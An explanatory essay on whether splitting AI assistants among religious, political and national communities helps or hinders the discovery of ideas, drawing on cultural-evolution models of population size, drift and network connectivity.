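# Does splitting AI assistants among communities help or hinder the discovery of good ideas?

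## What it means to split AI assistants among communities

AI assistants are programs such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that answer questions, draft text and carry out tasks in response to requests in ordinary language. More than a billion people use them for homework, tax forms, computer code and questions about how to live. Most share a handful of general-purpose products, but in the past few years religious entrepreneurs, political networks and governments have started to build their own. If people do part of their thinking with these programs, how a society divides them among communities may affect which ideas it comes up with and which it forgets.

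Fragmentation means dividing users by community among assistants that differ in training, instructions or values. A community-tailored assistant is built or adjusted to fit the beliefs, norms or needs of one community, whether religious, political, national or professional. The opposite of fragmentation is model monoculture, in which many people rely heavily on one AI model or a few very similar ones. The question is whether people find, keep and spread more good ideas, about both facts and morals, under fragmentation or monoculture. Much of the relevant research is older than chatbots, since anthropologists, economists and philosophers of science have long studied how dividing people into groups affects what the groups learn.

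### The layers of an assistant

An AI assistant is built in layers, and its maker can change some of them without changing the rest. The bottom layer is the base model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers set these numbers by training the network to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. This training determines much of what the assistant can do and the assumptions its answers reflect. It takes so much computing power that few organisations attempt it at full scale.

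Developers then train the model further by giving it examples of good answers, or by paying people to score its answers and adjusting its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Fine-tuning means adjusting a finished model on a smaller, specialised set of examples.

A company can customize an assistant without changing the model itself. It can write instructions, called a system prompt, that set the assistant's role and manner and are placed before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Many assistants also search a library of documents and add relevant passages alongside the user's question.

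The last layer is memory, the notes on a user that the program carries from one conversation to the next. It can matter more than expected. *Differentiation and personality in AI models*, an essay from Asimov's Addendum, describes a working method that its writer packaged for colleagues to run on Claude. The writer found that the method worked better with their own accumulated context than with anyone else's.

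Magisterium AI, a question-answering service for Catholics, shows how loosely these layers are connected. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *What is Catholic AI?*, founder Matthew Harvey Sanders said the service started on OpenAI's technology. His company, Longbeard, then tried an early Google model, which refused some questions about church teaching, before moving to Anthropic's Claude, then Google's Gemini, then an open-source model. Forbes' *This Startup Is Building ChatGPT For Catholics* later reported that the service relied on Gemini and GPT models. The assistant remained Catholic throughout because its Catholic character came from its instructions, some special tools (the models could not work out the day's Bible readings on their own) and, above all, a library that grew from about 600 church documents to more than 32,000.

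While Longbeard was renting Claude, a Catholic who asked Magisterium AI about forgiveness and an atheist who asked Claude directly were using much the same model, so the number of brands is a poor measure of the number of models. Even base models from rival companies can resemble one another, perhaps because developers train on the same data or on each other's outputs. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* suggests this explanation for Elon Musk's Grok.

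### Tailored assistants in late 2026

Demand for religious assistants comes partly from complaints about general ones. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports research showing that AI systems encourage people to discuss life's challenges with parents, teachers, friends and therapists, but not with pastors, rabbis or imams. An assistant that never mentions religion can make secularism the default without anyone choosing it.

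Sanders has come to think that a borrowed model cannot fully answer this complaint. Fine-tuning worked badly for Longbeard, so the company is now training its own base model, Ephrem. ThePrint's *New AI platform for Catholics will answer spiritual questions, offer readings* (2026) puts the launch in 2027. Sanders told The Cognitive Revolution that an early version with 3 billion parameters beat the next comparable model by 50 percent on Longbeard's own test of fidelity to church teaching. Sanders is selling the product, so this claim deserves some caution. The same version had trouble with reasoning and with languages other than English. Those abilities need large amounts of general text, and Longbeard had to mix in outside data to get them. A small community can therefore have its own base model, but the model will either be weak or be trained on much of the same text as everyone else's.

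The effect of tailoring a political chatbot depends heavily on which layer of the system is tailored. For Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots, including two from conservative social networks. Truth Social's chatbot, Truth Search, runs on an outside answer engine, Perplexity. The only clear change the researchers could find was in its sources. It cited the same handful of outlets for every question, which often had little relevance to the subject, and its answers still came out left of centre. Arya, from the network Gab, landed at the far conservative end of both quizzes, which the researchers attributed to successful fine-tuning. Its answers were also inconsistent, varying on 42.5 percent of the questions when the researchers repeated them.

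In a later test by the Washington Post, however, Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times more often than right-leaning ones (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The Post reached the model through a programming interface and supplied its own system prompt, whereas Brookings used the paid chatbot. This could explain the difference if much of Arya's conservatism comes from Gab's written instructions, which the Post's would have replaced. But the tests also used different formats (multiple-choice quizzes and 30-word answers), and Gab may have changed the model between them. It is therefore unclear whether a chatbot labeled conservative runs on a conservative model.

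National projects tend to work on the underlying model. Chile launched Latam-GPT on 10 February 2026. According to IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty*, its developers started from Llama 3.1, made by the American company Meta, and trained a 70-billion-parameter version mainly on Spanish and Portuguese text. They offer it as a foundation for governments, universities and firms to adapt. Dawn's *Chile launches Latam-GPT* gives a small example of the grievance behind the project. When asked for a typical Chilean man, ChatGPT produces a figure in a poncho with the Andes behind him.

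Latam-GPT is a regional model with an American base. Switzerland went further and trained its own model on a supercomputer in Lugano. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* describes the model as fully open, including its training data and code, so anyone may inspect or adapt it. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* reports that Current AI, an international partnership, has released an experimental chatbot, Alpha Chat, that runs on the Swiss model.

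None of these projects comes near the general assistants in use. ChatGPT's mobile app reached a billion monthly users in May 2026, by the estimate in Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026), and Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that Google's app has since passed the same mark. How concentrated the market looks depends on what one counts:

| What the estimate counts | Period | Result |
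|---|---|---|
| Users, on apps and the web | End of May 2026 | ChatGPT 46.4%, Gemini 27.7%, Claude 10.3% |
| Time spent in assistant apps | First quarter of 2026 | ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini together nearly 90% |
| Sessions across six chatbots | September 2026 | ChatGPT more than 81%, no rival at 10% |

The user shares come from Sensor Tower, as reported in Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). The session count, reported in EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026), comes from a different firm with different data. Both can be right if many people have a second assistant but rarely use it.

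*How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an OECD.AI analysis of web traffic in 37 countries up to March 2026, found that visitors to chatbot sites other than ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini almost always visit at least one of those three as well. The figures exclude programs that run on another company's model, as Magisterium AI has, so they probably understate how many people depend on the same few base models.

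### Four quantities that people confuse

Talk of "more" or "less" fragmentation runs together several things that can change separately.

The number of distinct models can change separately from the division into communities. If a million people who share an assistant are divided into ten groups, and each group gets an assistant with its own name and manner but the same base model, there is still only one underlying model. If all million people can instead choose freely among ten unrelated base models, there are ten models instead of one, but the people haven't been divided into communities.

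Splitting also changes the size of each community, meaning how many people work on problems together and learn from one another. In the ten-group case, it falls from a million to 100,000. With a fixed population, adding communities makes them smaller on average, so any benefit from having more communities comes with whatever disadvantages being smaller brings.

The flow between communities is the rate at which ideas from one community reach another and are considered there. Modelers call this rate migration, by analogy with animals that move between herds. Flow can be high even among many small groups, and it can fall close to zero, as in forecasts of communities that use their own AI to isolate themselves. The OECD.AI finding is weak evidence that flow is still fairly high. A person who asks one assistant about confession and another about a tax form can carry ideas between them, but people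 may keep the two kinds of question separate.

Finally, feedback can be strong or weak. Feedback here means evidence from the world that shows whether an idea is better than its rivals. A farmer who tries a new seed finds out at harvest how well it worked. In politics, results take longer to appear and people dispute them. Andrew Hall, a Stanford researcher whom Schaul interviewed, contrasts the speed of light, which a chatbot can simply state, with most political questions, where people must add their values to the facts. Longbeard's fidelity test measures whether an answer agrees with church teaching. It doesn't provide feedback in this sense, because even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the advice did anyone any good.

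Actual projects change these quantities in different combinations. Truth Search narrows the flow of sources to its users without adding a base model. Apertus does add one and, because anyone may build on it, need not narrow any flow. We could therefore infer little about how one project affects discovery from evidence about the other.

### Four steps of discovery

A society discovers good ideas in four steps. People produce an idea, keep it long enough to matter by writing it down or teaching it, spread it beyond those who first had it, and select among ideas by taking up better ones and dropping worse ones. Fragmentation can help with one step and harm another, which is a large part of why the question is hard.

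A teacher in a network of religious schools might work out a better way to teach fractions. If the network's own assistant steered the teacher in a direction that ChatGPT would not have suggested, fragmentation helped produce the idea.

Keeping the method could be harder, since a few retirements might be enough to lose it in a small network. Yet a tailored assistant can preserve what its community would otherwise neglect. Longbeard is using robots to scan church libraries in Rome, and Sanders told The Cognitive Revolution that the scans include books nobody has opened in a hundred years.

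Whether the method spreads depends on which sources other communities' assistants use. If they rely on a short list of approved sources, as Truth Search does, teachers elsewhere may never hear of it. A single shared assistant could bring the method to every school in the country within days, but it could spread a bad method just as quickly. In July 2025 Musk disliked Grok's answer to a question about the biggest threat to Western civilization. The next day, according to Brookings, he released a new version that gave a different answer.

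Good ideas about teaching fractions are fairly easy to select because schools can compare test results. Fragmentation may even help, since schools that all teach the same way have nothing to compare. If the teacher's idea had been about moral theology, no exam would settle whether it was good, and an assistant tuned to agree with the community would be unlikely to raise doubts that might settle the question.

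People draw opposite expectations from these steps. Some expect that having many assistants will lead to more experiments. Communities that start from different assumptions will try different things, and together they will find good ideas that a monoculture would have missed.

The other is that having many assistants entrenches errors. Dennis Petri, a scholar of religious freedom who turned down an invitation to help train a conservative chatbot, argues in *The danger of trusting a chatbot with the right opinions* (Christian Daily International) that each camp will end up with a machine that repeats the camp's existing views. He says people need help finding out that they are wrong.

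## Population size and the loss of ideas in small communities

Both of these expectations assume that a community keeps its ideas, but a small community may lose some of them. Much of the research on this loss starts from a model that the anthropologist Joseph Henrich built to explain why the people of Tasmania seem to have lost useful tools after rising seas cut their island off from Australia. His model shows how a group can get worse at something even though everyone in it tries to learn from the best.

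### How a group gets worse by copying its best member

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, imagines N people who share a skill, such as making nets. Each learner tries to copy the best net-maker. Most fall short because watching someone work reveals only part of what they know. Occasionally, a learner becomes better than the expert through luck or a useful mistake. The examples are about tools, but Henrich (2006) explained that "skill" in the model includes knowledge too.

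Two numbers describe the copying. The first, α (alpha), is how far the most common result falls below the expert's skill, and it is larger for skills that are harder to learn. The second, β (beta), is how widely the learners' results vary. Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. This tail makes the average result better than the most common one by 0.577β, so the average learner ends up α − 0.577β below the expert.

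But the expert was well above the average person to begin with. If skills in the group follow the same curve, the best of N people is typically β ln N above the group's average, where ln N is the natural logarithm of N. Bigger groups have better experts, for the same reason that the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest person in a village. So the group's average rises by β ln N because everyone copies the expert, and falls by α − 0.577β because they copy imperfectly. Together:

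change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Suppose that α is 7 and β is 1, in points on some test of skill. The average loss in copying is then 6.4 points, whatever the size of the group. Here is what happens to 2,000 people when we divide them into closed groups of equal size:

| Number of groups | People in each | Expert's lead over the average | Loss in copying | Change per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
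| 1 | 2,000 | 7.6 | 6.4 | +1.2 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 6.9 | 6.4 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 500 | 6.2 | 6.4 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 200 | 5.3 | 6.4 | −1.1 |

A group neither improves nor declines when ln N equals α/β − 0.577, which in this example means about 616 people. The 2,000 people keep improving when they learn together, but get steadily worse when split into ten closed groups, even with the same talents. This happens because only about one learner in 1,100 outdoes the expert. A group of 2,000 will have at least one such learner in about five generations out of six, and a group of 200 in only about one out of six.

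The formula also implies that people who make different mistakes (a larger β) learn faster as a group than people who all make the same ones. It also implies that a group that shrinks loses hard skills first. Its members may keep improving at simple tasks while they lose the difficult ones, until they are left with techniques easy enough for a group of their size.

The effect of population size is also logarithmic, so division is less dangerous for large populations than the example might suggest. Dividing any population by ten reduces skill growth by 2.3β per generation. If we split a million people into ten closed groups of 100,000, the only skills that would go from improving to declining are extremely hard ones, with α/β between about 12.1 and 14.4.

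N in this formula is the effective population size, meaning the number of people who learn from one another, which can be very different from the census count. Ten villages of 200 people whose net-makers visit one another regularly may have an effective size close to 2,000. A city of a million might have only forty people who know how to build an organ, so its effective size for that craft would be about forty.

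### Losing ideas by chance

A group can also lose an idea without anyone's skill declining. If only three people in a village know a remedy and none of them happens to pass it on, the village loses it. This is cultural drift, the chance change or loss of ideas and skills. It affects small groups more because fewer people know each idea or skill.

Henrich doubts that drift alone explains what happened in Tasmania, because chance is no more likely to remove the hardest skills than easier ones. Over thousands of years, people should also have reinvented useful things they had lost by accident. In his own model, reinvention doesn't help much, because a group too small to keep a skill will lose it again.

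The effect of drift on a divided population depends on how much each person can remember. Ben-Oren, Kolodny and Creanza (2023), in *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, simulated populations split into guilds, groups of specialists that share no tools with other groups. People invent tools at a fixed rate. A guild is more likely to lose any one tool if it is small or if its members have many tools to remember. With the default settings, ten guilds together hold more tools than one undivided pool only if the population is above 813. At 1,000 people, the ten guilds had about 3,540 tools and the single pool about 2,850. When the researchers then cut the population to 200, the guilds kept about 170 tools and the pool about 850.

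This is a mixed result for fragmentation, and I think it makes fragmentation look better than it is. Guilds divide up the work, so potters need not know what boatbuilders know, but religious or political communities mostly don't. Each needs people who can teach fractions, for example, and much of what one community knows will duplicate what the others know. The guilds' advantage also comes entirely from the limits of human memory, which a searchable library relaxes. If we remove the memory limit from the researchers' equation but keep some chance of loss, the number of tools a pool can hold grows with the square of its size. Ten separate guilds would then hold a tenth as many tools in total as one pool of the same combined size, however large the population.

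### Tasmania and the Pacific islands

Rising seas separated Tasmania from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and spear-throwers.

The Tasmanians may never have had some of these things, but Henrich cites archaeological evidence that they lost others. At Rocky Cape, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by 3 to 1 7,000 years ago and by 15 to 1 4,000 years ago. The bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Meanwhile, the stone tools became somewhat finer, which fits a model in which people lose hard skills but keep improving at easy ones.

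Henrich estimates that about 800 Tasmanians could learn a given craft from one another. By his formula, a group of that size would lose any skill with α/β above roughly 7.3. He had no measurements of α or β for bone tools, so the model fits the Tasmanian case only loosely.

Henrich argues that the missing tools would have been useful in Tasmania's climate. The people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, lived in a similar or harsher climate and hunted much the same kinds of animals, and they had bows, several sorts of net, barbed spears and sewn clothing. They had also stayed in contact with larger populations to the north.

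*Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared ten Pacific island societies around the time of early contact with Europeans. Kline and Boyd counted each society's tools for fishing and gathering seafood, and scored each tool by its number of working parts. A stick for prying clams off a reef scored one, and a crab trap with a baited lever scored 16. Societies with larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones. Islands suit the question because the sea limits contact, so a head count comes closer to the effective population size than it would on a continent. But ten societies are a small sample, and one of them, Hawaii, had 275,000 people.

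Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found a similar pattern in a larger study, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, which covered 40 groups of small-scale farmers and herders. Population size accounted for 27 percent of the variation in how many kinds of food-getting tools the groups had, and 39 percent of the variation in those tools' total number of parts. The risk of running out of food, a rival explanation, accounted for no significant additional variation.

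### The dispute over population size

Mark Collard, who led that study, also co-wrote the best-known criticism of the idea, *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016). Its first objection is to the assumption that learners copy the most skilled person. In simulations where people copy only their parents, or whatever most others do, population size makes no difference to skill. Studies of small-scale societies suggest that parents do much of the teaching. A group that is getting worse at a craft could also practise more.

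They say archaeologists know of only one type of artifact that the Tasmanians stopped making, the bone point. It was easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end against something rough. Long after they gave it up, Tasmanians were still making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are surely harder to make. Read had already concluded in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012) that neither the Tasmanian nor the Oceanic data support Henrich's model.

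Vaesen and colleagues also found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other explanation. Only two, the Oceanic study and the one on farmers and herders, supported population size as the explanation, and neither controlled for specialization. Larger societies can support full-time blacksmiths and carpenters, who have more time to master complicated work, so these societies might have more complex tools even if Henrich's mechanism had no effect.

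Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied later that year in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They point out that the 2004 paper had already considered copying from parents. If learners copy their parents most of the time and the best person only occasionally, skills change more slowly but the break-even size stays the same. The effect of population size vanishes only if people never copy someone better than their parents. People do seem to learn from more skilled people outside the family. Aka foragers in central Africa report learning most skills from a parent, but young men also learn hunting from great elephant hunters.

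Their best argument is that most of the negative studies compared hunter-gatherer groups by census size, even though many of these groups traded, intermarried and borrowed tools from one another. One dataset treats nine groups of Shoshone, a people of the American West, as separate populations. The counts are also doubtful. Most of the negative results rely on one source, and only one of its figures for 15 communities in and around California matched an older survey of the census evidence. It gave 360 people for a group that the survey put at 3,900.

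I find this partly persuasive, because a study that doesn't measure effective population size provides little evidence about its effect. But the difficulty of measuring it also makes the theory hard to refute. The reply also leaves the criticisms of the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper. Tasmania is the most famous example of the theory and probably the weakest. The islands and the farming societies are better evidence, and *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity* (2023) notes that the theory may predict more about food-producing societies than about hunter-gatherers.

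### When more examples do not help

Experiments avoid the problem of counting because the researchers decide who can learn from whom. Several have found that larger groups are better at keeping or improving skills. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) reports an exception, from a study of 543 Australian university students that was designed to isolate the effect of size.

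Each student had five minutes to fold a sheet of paper into a plane that would fly as far as possible. The next student in the chain had 90 seconds to study the plane and a note of how far it had flown, and then built another. Each chain ran for eight generations. In some chains, students saw one plane from the generation before. In others they saw two or four, for 90 seconds each. A further 31 students worked alone and built eight planes in a row.

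Larger groups started with an advantage, since the best of four first attempts usually flew further than a single attempt, but they did not build on it. From the first generation to the eighth, flights got 1.21 metres longer in the chains where students saw one plane. The change was 0.22 metres with two planes and −0.23 metres with four, neither clearly different from zero. Students who worked alone gained 1.38 metres.

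The researchers suspect that the students had too much to remember. People can hold only about four items in mind at once, and each plane came with a shape, a way of folding it and a distance. Judges who compared photographs found that students who had seen more planes copied them less faithfully. In Henrich's terms, α grew with N and cancelled the benefit. The researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory and mention another possible cause. Planes in the larger groups had more folds, which may have made them harder to copy.

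In the earlier experiments where larger groups did better, participants could pick out the most successful person and ignore everyone else. Fay and colleagues deliberately prevented this. Their largest groups also had only four people per generation, so the experiment is better evidence of how many examples a learner can take in than of how large a community should be. A large population is useful to a learner who can find its best ideas. An AI assistant could do some of this sorting, but only where there is feedback, such as the students' flight distances, to show which ideas are best.

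### What a community with an AI assistant can still lose

Henrich's net-makers had no writing. A computer file copies almost perfectly, so α and β are both close to zero for stored text, and the formula predicts no change in a group of any size. Ten people can therefore preserve an encyclopedia as well as ten million can, but they have to improve it on purpose, because exact copies contain no lucky mistakes. If small communities with their own assistants still lose ideas, it will be because keeping an idea in use takes more than storing the text.

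Some knowledge consists of practical skills and habits. After European contact, weavers in Tonga lost a technique that had impressed Captain Cook's expedition. Henrich and colleagues describe how an old, tattered piece from a museum collection later gave people a starting point for reconstructing it. The stored piece made the recovery possible, but people still had to relearn the technique. They would likewise have to relearn how to calm a classroom or sit with the dying, even if records survived. An assistant could help by patiently explaining such skills to anyone who asks, which would lower α. It could also do so much of the work that fewer people practise, which would lower N. I don't know of evidence on which effect is larger.

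A text can survive and still drop out of use, like the unopened books that Longbeard is scanning in Rome. Perfect copying does not prevent this kind of drift, because an idea stays in use only if people keep coming across it. A small community asks fewer questions, so any given document is less likely to come up, though an assistant that searches the community's own library can partly make up for this.

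An assistant often has far fewer maintainers than users. A religious assistant might have a million users but depend on a dozen people who choose its documents, notice its mistakes and know how to correct them. The population size N for this kind of knowledge is then twelve. Henrich and colleagues describe a similar case in the ancient Levant. A handful of potters who worked only for the elite used a wheel technique that was more efficient than shaping pots by hand. The technique disappeared when upheavals brought down the elite, and it lasted only once enough potters knew it for it to survive such shocks. An assistant that depends on one company or one donor is fragile in the same way. If the company failed, the documents would probably survive, but its staff would take much of their know-how with them.

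Training an AI model also copies ideas imperfectly. A model is more likely to learn something that appears often in its training text than something that appears once, so a model trained on a small community's writings may miss some of the community's ideas. This loss depends more on how much the community has written than on how many members it has, and it mostly disappears if the community adapts a large shared model instead of training its own.

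How much this matters depends on whether the communities are closed. The groups of 200 in the worked example learn nothing from one another, whereas nearly everyone who visits a smaller chatbot site also visits ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. As long as that continues, a small community with its own assistant can draw on a population much larger than its own. If members came to rely on the community's assistant alone, its effective size would shrink even if nobody left. Hard, practised skills that only a few hundred members share would be most at risk.

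## Connection between groups and the variety of ideas

In Henrich's model, one large population in which everyone can learn from the most skilled person does best. But when people can all see the best solution so far, they tend to adopt it and drop their own ideas, including some that would have turned out better with more work. Whether this helps or hurts a society depends a good deal on the problem it is trying to solve.

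### Rugged landscapes

Researchers often picture a problem as a landscape. Each point is a possible solution, and its height is how well that solution works. Someone who improves a solution by small changes is walking uphill. If the landscape has a single hill, every walker reaches the same summit. A rugged landscape has many peaks of different heights, so a walker can get stuck on a low one, because every small step from there leads down.

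The NK model, which comes from evolutionary biology, is a standard recipe for making such landscapes. A solution consists of N yes-or-no choices. Each choice contributes something between 0 and 1, and the size of its contribution depends on that choice and on K of the others. The score of a solution is the average contribution:

score = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) / N

If K is 0, people can settle each choice separately, and the landscape has one peak. As K rises, a change that improves one part of a solution is more likely to worsen another. When every choice affects every other (K = N − 1) and the contributions are random, the landscape has 2^N/(N + 1) peaks on average, which is two for three choices and about 50,000 for twenty.

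Suppose that teachers of fractions have three choices to make, and that each choice affects how well the other two work. Here are some invented test scores:

| Lessons start with | Pupils work | Practice consists of | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Alone | Drills | 60 |
| Pictures | Alone | Drills | 44 |
| Rules | In pairs | Drills | 42 |
| Rules | Alone | Open problems | 40 |
| Pictures | In pairs | Drills | 50 |
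| Pictures | Alone | Open problems | 48 |
| Rules | In pairs | Open problems | 45 |
| Pictures | In pairs | Open problems | 75 |

The first and last rows are the two peaks. A teacher who uses rules, solitary work and drills loses at least 16 points by changing any one of them, and would have to change all three to reach 75.

If four teachers whose classes score 60, 50, 48 and 45 all copy the best of the four, their average rises from about 51 to 60 and stays there. If they instead ignore one another, and each tests one random change per term and keeps it only when scores rise, their average will be about 58 after one term and 62 after two. In the long run, the three who started lower will reach 75, while the one who started at 60 will stay there until someone tells them what the others are doing.

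In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman published simulations in which networks of problem solvers searched NK landscapes. Each solver copied a contact who was doing better or, if no contact was, tried a small change of its own. Networks that spread information quickly were ahead early on, but slower networks ended with better solutions.

Real people converge too. In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) asked people to guess numbers and showed them their neighbours' guesses and scores. Members of a group tended to settle on similar answers even when a different answer was just as good.

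### Two paths that have to meet

In the teaching example, variety helps because one of several separate attempts may reach the highest peak. Variety can also supply the parts for recombination, which means making a new idea by joining ideas that arose separately. A wheelbarrow, for example, combines a wheel with a lever, so nobody could have made one in a society that had only wheels.

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, designed an experiment around recombination. They recruited 144 students in Montpellier for a computer game about stopping a virus. On each trial, a player had 25 seconds to mix three ingredients into a remedy. The six starting ingredients made 56 possible remedies. One of these unlocked a new ingredient, A1, and another unlocked B1. The best remedy containing A1 unlocked A2, which led in the same way to A3, and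 B1 likewise led to B2 and then B3. To unlock a fourth-level ingredient, a player had to put A3 and B3 in the same remedy.

The students played in groups of six for 72 trials. In half of the 24 groups, everyone saw after every trial what the other five had mixed, how well it scored and what it unlocked. The researchers divided each of the other groups into three pairs. For the first 36 trials, these players saw only their partner's results. After that, one player joined another pair for three trials and returned to their own pair for three, then another player did the same, until all six had made a visit.

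| Third-level ingredients found | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 50% | 91.7% |
| B3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Both | 0% | 58.3% |

The counts in the last row are none of twelve groups and seven of twelve. If connection made no difference, a gap that large would occur in about one experiment in 200. All seven groups that found both ingredients then combined them.

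The fully connected groups failed because their members learned quickly from success. In almost 70 percent of cases, players took up a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery. After that, going back to start the other path meant earning fewer points. *Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality* (Moser and Smaldino, 2023), which describes a later simulation of the game, lists the scores. The best remedies at the first three levels are worth 48, 109 and 188 points, and the first one that joins the two paths is worth 358. A player who was making 188-point remedies on the A path could earn at most 48 points from the first step of the B path, and the students' pay depended on their total score. On average, the fully connected groups made their best remedy after 35 trials and did not improve on it in the second half of the game.

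The partly connected groups lagged at first, and five of the twelve never combined the paths. In three of these, all the pairs had happened to take the same path, so visitors had nothing new to offer. In the other two, the pairs had taken different paths, but the less successful players learned through a visit that someone else was doing better. They switched to that player's path, and the group lost its variety before anyone could use it.

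The game leaves out the loss of knowledge that Henrich worried about. Players could hardly lose an ingredient, because they could look up how to make any that their group had found. Derex and Boyd expect small, isolated groups outside the laboratory to lose more knowledge and invent more slowly. The game also guaranteed a large reward for joining two paths, which real problems do not, although history has many examples of useful combinations. In the thirteenth century, for instance, shipbuilders adopted the iron hinges used on castle and cathedral doors to mount rudders.

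### How many groups are best

*Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) includes both variety and loss in the same model. It simulates 600 people in one group, five groups of 120, ten groups of 60 or sixty groups of ten.

Ideas in the model grow on a branching tree. People start with idea A or idea B. A can lead to AA or AB, each of these can lead to two more, and so on. An idea's complexity is its height on the tree. At each time step, three things happen:

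1. Each person has a 0.5 percent chance of inventing something, always by extending the most complex idea they know.
2. People copy ideas from the other members of their group. Each level of an idea carries a 20 percent chance of error, so a learner gets a five-level idea exactly right about a third of the time and a ten-level idea about a tenth of the time.
3. Each person has a 1 percent chance of spending the next time step in another group, taking all their ideas along.

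The researchers then varied how much invention depends on variety. To extend an idea of complexity C, a person must already know at least C^r different ideas. When r is 1, the steps that led up to the idea are enough. When r is larger, the person also needs ideas from other branches. Here is the number of groups that reached the most complex ideas in each case:

| r | Ideas needed to extend a five-level idea | Best number of groups |
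|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 1.3 | 8 | 5 |
| 1.6 | 13 | 10 |

A single group of 600 keeps complex ideas very well, because so many people try to copy each one that somebody gets it right. But its members all explore the same few branches, and when r is above 1 they run short of the other ideas they need. Sixty groups of ten start out on different branches but cannot keep anything complex. The best arrangement is the least division that still supplies enough variety. The researchers tried only four ways of dividing the population, so five and ten are rough figures, and they would probably change with the number of people and the difficulty of copying.

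With ten groups and r at 1.6, complexity fell as the researchers raised the chance of a visit between groups in steps from 1 percent to 10 percent. People are twice as likely to make a visit as to invent something at 1 percent and twenty times as likely at 10 percent, so at the higher rate groups hear about one another's ideas before they have developed any of their own. In this model, fewer visits always lead to more complex ideas in the end, although those ideas take longer to appear. This is partly because the model assumes that visitors go home after one step, so contact never helps a struggling group to grow.

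In *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, Creanza, Kolodny and Feldman (2017) made different assumptions and found that connection nearly always helped. In one of their simulations, a population of 50 people ended up with about 40,000 tools, but the same population split into two isolated halves had about 8,000. Letting people move between the halves raised the number. A rare migrant set off a burst of new combinations that slowly faded, while frequent migration kept the number of tools permanently higher.

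The two models give different results because people in them respond differently to a better idea. In the model of Creanza and colleagues, populations never invent the same major tool independently, any two major tools can combine into something useful, and nobody gives up one line of work because another gives better results. Variety therefore doesn't depend on isolation, which only causes losses. In the tree model, people in one group pull each other onto the same branches. Real communities presumably do some of both, and how much they gain from separation depends on how readily people abandon their own projects.

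### Experiments in which more connection won

In *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested the idea that slow networks do better on hard problems. They ran 256 web-based experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a rugged map for the most rewarding spot. Networks in which information could reach everyone in few steps did better than slower ones. This was a serious challenge to the simulations because it came from real people and many trials.

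Derex and Boyd think the map explains the difference. Players could jump from any spot to any other, so a group on a mediocre peak might find a better one with a single lucky guess. In the remedy game, players had to find A1 and A2 before they could find A3. Many technologies resemble the remedy game, because people can't try an idea until they have the ideas it builds on. A search for a good advertising slogan is probably closer to the map.

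The best network also depends on how people choose what to copy. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) reports simulations in which groups do better in inefficient networks when people copy the best performer they can see, and in efficient networks when people copy the most common solution among their contacts. A likely reason is that conformists adopt a new solution only after it becomes popular, which slows its spread even when everyone is connected.

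A more recent explanation is that people in real groups do more than copy. In *Copy or collaborate?*, Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) simulated 16 people on maps generated with Mason and Watts's method. Each person could see the neighbouring spots and some more distant ones that matched a personal skill. People who copied moved to the spot of their most successful contact. People who collaborated stayed where they were and asked their contacts to look for better spots from that same position. For example, a doctor copies by adopting a colleague's diagnosis and collaborates by asking a heart specialist to look at the same patient.

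A network in which people stood in a line and talked only to those next to them did better than one in which everyone talked to everyone when all of them copied, but worse when all of them collaborated. Copying harmed exploration so much that the best solution in a fully connected group of copiers was worse than the best one found by people who never spoke. It did raise the average by letting the weaker members catch up.

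The researchers also tried having people collaborate for some rounds and copy afterwards. With even one round of collaboration at the start, the fully connected network did better than the line on both the best solution and the average. If this holds outside the simulation, a society could get much of the benefit of separation by delaying copying instead. An AI assistant could copy for its users by giving everyone the best-known recipe, or collaborate with them by looking at a cook's own half-finished recipe as a chemist would.

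Akçakır and colleagues suggest an experiment that restricts people to copying, to see whether slow networks then do better. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) had already reported a similar experiment. In 16 competitions, groups of data scientists worked on difficult statistical problems and adopted a solution only if it was better than the one they had. The groups with inefficient networks consistently found better solutions. Together with the Montpellier game, this is decent evidence that the effect in the simulations also occurs among people when they copy whatever scores highest. The result from Mason and Watts is equally good evidence that the effect doesn't extend to every hard problem.

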